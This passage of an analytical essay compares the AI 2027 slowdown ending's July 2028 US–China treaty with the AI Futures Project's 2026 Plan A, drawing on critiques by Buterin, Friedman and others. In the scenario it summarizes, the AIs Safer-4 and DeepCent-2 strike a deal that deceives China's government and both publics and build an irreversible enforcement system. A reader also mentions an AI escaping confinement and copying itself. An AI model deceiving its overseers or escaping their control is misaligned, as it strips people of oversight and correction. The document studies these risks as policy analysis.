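The AI Futures Project had invited this kind of reply, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In Harms's month-by-month sketch, no American company has a clear lead, China may be level or ahead by August 2027 despite its shortage of chips, and talks on cooperation collapse "for stupid human reasons". A China in that position would have much less reason to ask for a slowdown in December.

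### July 2025: the danger of a single protector

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario's leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. He leaves aside the argument over dates, which had occupied most critics. Most of his essay is about the race ending, and when he mentions Consensus-1 he means the version that kills nearly everyone. He never discusses the July 2028 treaty, but two of his conclusions apply to it.

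He favours an agreement of broadly this type. He thinks the least intrusive and most robust way to slow dangerous AI probably involves a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and that the secure chips defenders need would also help inspectors verify it. His main worry is that military-adjacent organisations would push hard for an exemption. If they got one, progress would continue only in secret military projects, and the risk might rise. The July 2028 treaty does better on this point than he might fear, since Consensus-1 is meant to control most of each country's weapons, but the American chips outside OpenBrain could still stay out of the exchange.

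Buterin's other conclusion counts against the ending even if the treaty works perfectly. He rejects the idea that safety lies in building one dominant AI and making sure it is aligned, because nobody would have a defence if it later went wrong. He doesn't see how people in the slowdown ending could ever stop depending on "one single superintelligent mind". He would rather have several centres of power with good defences against disease, hacking and manipulation. By 2030 the ending has a world government under American control and an enforcement system that voters cannot replace.

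### July 2026: the deal the authors do recommend

In July 2026, the authors gave their fullest answer to what should happen. The announcement of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Six people wrote it, including Kokotajlo and Larsen. Alexander contributed some writing but isn't a co-author this time.

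For the slowdown ending, the team had asked how people might plausibly survive a bad situation. For Plan A it gave itself one advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Alexander's blog, explains that America makes only good choices in this story, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to cheat whenever that pays. Superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, comes in 2040. The main steps are:

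1. In the late 2020s, several shocks like the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos models convince the US government that it has lost control. It fears that China would pull ahead if America slowed alone, so the president proposes joint regulation.
2. China agrees. It shares the fear of losing control, and it is behind, so an enforced tie is better than its likely result.
3. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can check that every chip goes to a licensed customer.
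4. They find the existing chips from sales records and from the size and power use of data centres. The team estimates that they could find 98.5%.
5. They move the chips to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other country can audit.
6. They let AI advance under a ceiling on its abilities, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the greatest human experts and set them to work on alignment.
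7. Around 2040, when they are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the last word on a few matters such as launching nuclear weapons.

| | Treaty of July 2028 | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who negotiates | DeepCent-2 and Safer-4; both governments then accept | The two governments, after an American president proposes a deal |
| When | After both countries have superhuman AI | Before an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs |
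| What the deal limits | Which AI a chip can run | How capable AI may become, and how fast |
| How the two sides check | Inspectors watch the exchange of chips, then Consensus-1 enforces the terms | Inspectors watch factories and data centres, and monitoring equipment reports on the chips |
| What China gains | Peace, until its government falls around 2030 | Shared research, time to catch up and a place near the frontier |
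| Who is deceived | China's government and both publics | Nobody by design, though each side assumes that the other may cheat |

Plan A is closer to the deal that the diplomats failed to reach in December 2027 than to the treaty that followed. China wanted a mutual slowdown in those talks, and Plan A gives it one. Neither government has to rely on a superhuman AI's claims when it signs. Rodriguez and Cox also describe Plan A as keeping the process reversible, whereas the two AIs in the slowdown ending build Consensus-1 so that nobody can reverse it.

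By 2040, though, the two stories look more alike. In Alexander's account, countries may give AIs their own values, and the AIs then settle conflicts through economic bargaining that humans can't follow. If a leader tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, an aligned AI refuses. The authors also discuss how to divide up galaxies, but left that out of the main text for fear of putting off Washington policymakers. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 bargain over the same things in July 2028. The authors recommend spending a decade making sure the AIs can be trusted before letting them bargain this way.

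### Can one deal satisfy both capitals?

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi predicted that most people would never read the plan and would reduce it to a few sentences, including "slow down" and "make a deal with China". Dave Friedman makes the most developed objection to the idea of a deal in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He credits the authors with honesty for putting the chance of Plan A happening at only 3–15% and for including their own analysis, which gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. But he argues that these admissions expose the main problem, that the story takes for granted the political change it needs.

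According to Friedman, Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Those are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal kept a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment with better technology. Inspectors can help establish whether a country has broken a rule, but they can't make it like the terms or give it a reason to stay when its leaders or relative power change.

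An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the two countries are again dividing a prize worth 1 and will race without a deal. Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and Beijing thinks it has a 40% chance, so at least one of them is too optimistic. Each also sees some chance, c, that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

| Chance of catastrophe, c | Washington expects from racing | Beijing expects from racing | Total | Is a deal possible? |
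|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.38 | 1.14 | No |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | Yes |

If c, the chance of catastrophe, is 5%, no division of the prize satisfies both sides, however good the inspections are. The smallest shares they would accept add up to less than the whole prize only when c is more than one in six. Neither side would sign without verification, but the fear of catastrophe makes a bargain possible.

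The AI Futures Project expects that fear to grow. According to Friedman, Plan A's Q&A suggests that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't yet appreciate how important superintelligence is and will change its position once it does. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics. He argues that Chinese leaders might understand the risk and still prefer a weaker AI industry to an international scheme that exposed their research, limited their armed forces and loosened the Party's control. Harms had made a related complaint in 2025 about AI 2027's chapter "China Wakes Up". In his experience, societies change their minds gradually and rarely reach a wildly different view without a big event.

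The July 2028 treaty avoids Friedman's objection only by deceiving China's leaders, who never see the real terms. An open treaty would have to satisfy both a Chinese government that wants to survive and a president who has already rejected a compromise.

Alexander's argument for Plan A starts from the claim that, if AI is as powerful as the authors think, it will create a surplus big enough for everyone, and even a slow world would grow faster than most enthusiasts for fast AI imagine. He mentions cures for cancer by 2035 and economic growth of more than 100% a year. This should appeal to people who expect modest gains from AI, but it is less likely to persuade a government that believes in the same surplus and expects to take all of it by winning the AI race.

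The authors acknowledge that unequal growth creates another difficulty. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years ((2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). This would recreate the commitment problem of December 2027. Plan A would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor, so the two governments would have to agree on economic growth as well as on AI.

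Friedman also doubts that either state could carry out the plan. American laboratories and data centres are privately owned, Congress controls spending, and courts protect property. China can direct companies and build quickly, but is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure about military work. In his reading, Plan A is written as if each country had the strengths of both. This objection applies more strongly to the slowdown ending, where both countries replace their chips within months.

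A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a president who believed in superintelligence would never leave it to private companies, and that one who didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China. This objection applies more to Plan A, which keeps Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in business, than to the 2028 treaty. In the slowdown ending, the leading American project is already under a committee of officials and executives by July 2028, and the Chinese one is under the state.

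Another reader, at Astral Codex Ten, said that only Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China, and asked who could make this deal within three or four years. The authors don't claim to know. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right course "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Alexander argues that publishing is still worthwhile because big political changes happen in crises, when people who already have a workable plan have the advantage.

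### Cheating and collapse

The authors don't want the deal to last forever. Alexander points out that New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, ran into trouble over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A 48% chance of failure in ten years is roughly 6% a year if the risk is constant. As chips and algorithms improve, someone may eventually be able to train a dangerous AI on a few hidden computers, and inspectors could not then rule it out.

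In the meantime a government could hide some chips. The team assumes that a covert project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research. The covert project would therefore have 0.5% as much compute as the declared research. If speed is proportional to compute, it would need 200 years to match one year of that research at full speed. Under the square-root rule discussed earlier for hidden data centres, it would need about 14 years. Both figures fit the authors' claim that a secret project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. With the 5% share in AI 2027, the project would need only four and a half years under the square-root rule, so most of the added delay comes from finding more of the chips.

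The AI Futures Project puts a covert project's chance of victory under Plan A below 10%, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. One reader replied that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing the deal and cheating even if its secret project failed. The reply has some force, because China loses little from a failed secret project that nobody discovers. Plan A therefore needs a severe penalty for cheating as well as a good chance of detecting it. It also needs China to value America's slowdown more than it minds its own. In the slowdown ending, Beijing could make the same calculation in August 2028, but DeepCent-2 would be running the secret project and would have its own share of space to protect.

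*Additional research for Plan A*, the team's list of open questions, says that many members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain about these estimates. Alexander, who has recommended grants for organisations building monitoring equipment, thinks the technology could be ready in one to two years, but Friedman reports that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

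The collapse of the deal could be worse than never having made it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets compute keep growing, by about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. If the agreement failed, both countries could resume software research with up to 10,000 times as much compute as before, and an intelligence explosion would go much faster. The AI Futures Project prefers growth in compute partly because new algorithms can leak to a covert project, so this protection against cheating also makes a breakdown more dangerous.

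This objection doesn't apply to the July 2028 treaty, because the intelligence explosion has already happened by then. If that treaty failed halfway through the exchange of chips, the danger would be a war between two countries full of robots.

Plan A would punish cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction". Chinese data centres would stand in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them. Friedman objects that valuable and vulnerable sites tempt each side to strike first in a crisis, unlike nuclear submarines, which can survive an attack and retaliate. He adds that Canada and Mongolia might object, as might Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies the chip controls depend on. The July 2028 treaty also leaves these countries out.

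*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* complains that Plan A explains in great detail how each government would see the other's chips and could destroy them, but has almost nothing on how the two would decide which uses of those chips to allow. *Total research transparency would be nice* offers an answer, describing the "beating heart" of the plan as a promise by each side to let the other see all its AI research, which would then guide the rules. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish everything except the model weights. Open research would help both governments argue from the same facts, but they could still want different limits, and Plan A would need some way to settle that, as would the treaty of July 2028.

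Many readers thought that tracking AI chips would mean living under constant surveillance. Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on Astral Codex Ten, recalling a Washington insider's complaint that people in Silicon Valley treat ordinary regulation as something only a world dictatorship could enforce. Plan A would register and audit AI chips. The treaty chips of August 2028 go much further, because they will not run any AI that breaks the treaty.

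### Stricter and more modest proposals

The authors sketched several shorter scenarios alongside Plan A. In Plan S, governments stop frontier AI development completely. hardlyworking1 writes in *Executive summary* that the team doesn't recommend this because a complete pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps in worse political conditions, and because a longer pause would give a secret project more time.

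In the LessWrong discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic also wanted to restrict what researchers may publish, arguing that a better learning algorithm could make limits on data centres useless. Another participant answered that if such an algorithm stayed inside American and Chinese laboratories, both governments could run it secretly and the deal would become unstable. One of the authors said he was open to stricter rules if there were enough political will, but that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He also conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". A contributor from Lightcone, some of whose staff worked on the scenario, suggested a version that mainly restricts the supply of compute, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

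Others would wait for more evidence. A reader at Astral Codex Ten who doubts that superintelligence is near promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10% or put more than 20% of workers out of a job. He would also accept proof of a much more serious security threat, such as an agent that broke out of its confinement and secretly copied itself elsewhere. A president who shared his view would have little reason to slow OpenBrain in October 2027, when unemployment in the scenario has barely risen, unless the memo convinced him.

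Friedman would start with even smaller steps: crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific catastrophic abilities, limited access to declared civilian data centres, human control over nuclear launches and conditional relief from export controls. Each obligation would be narrow, and countries could withdraw after a notice period. He sees something like Plan A as a possible but distant endpoint. By the end of September 2026, Trump and Xi had agreed on one of his proposals, a channel for reporting AI incidents.
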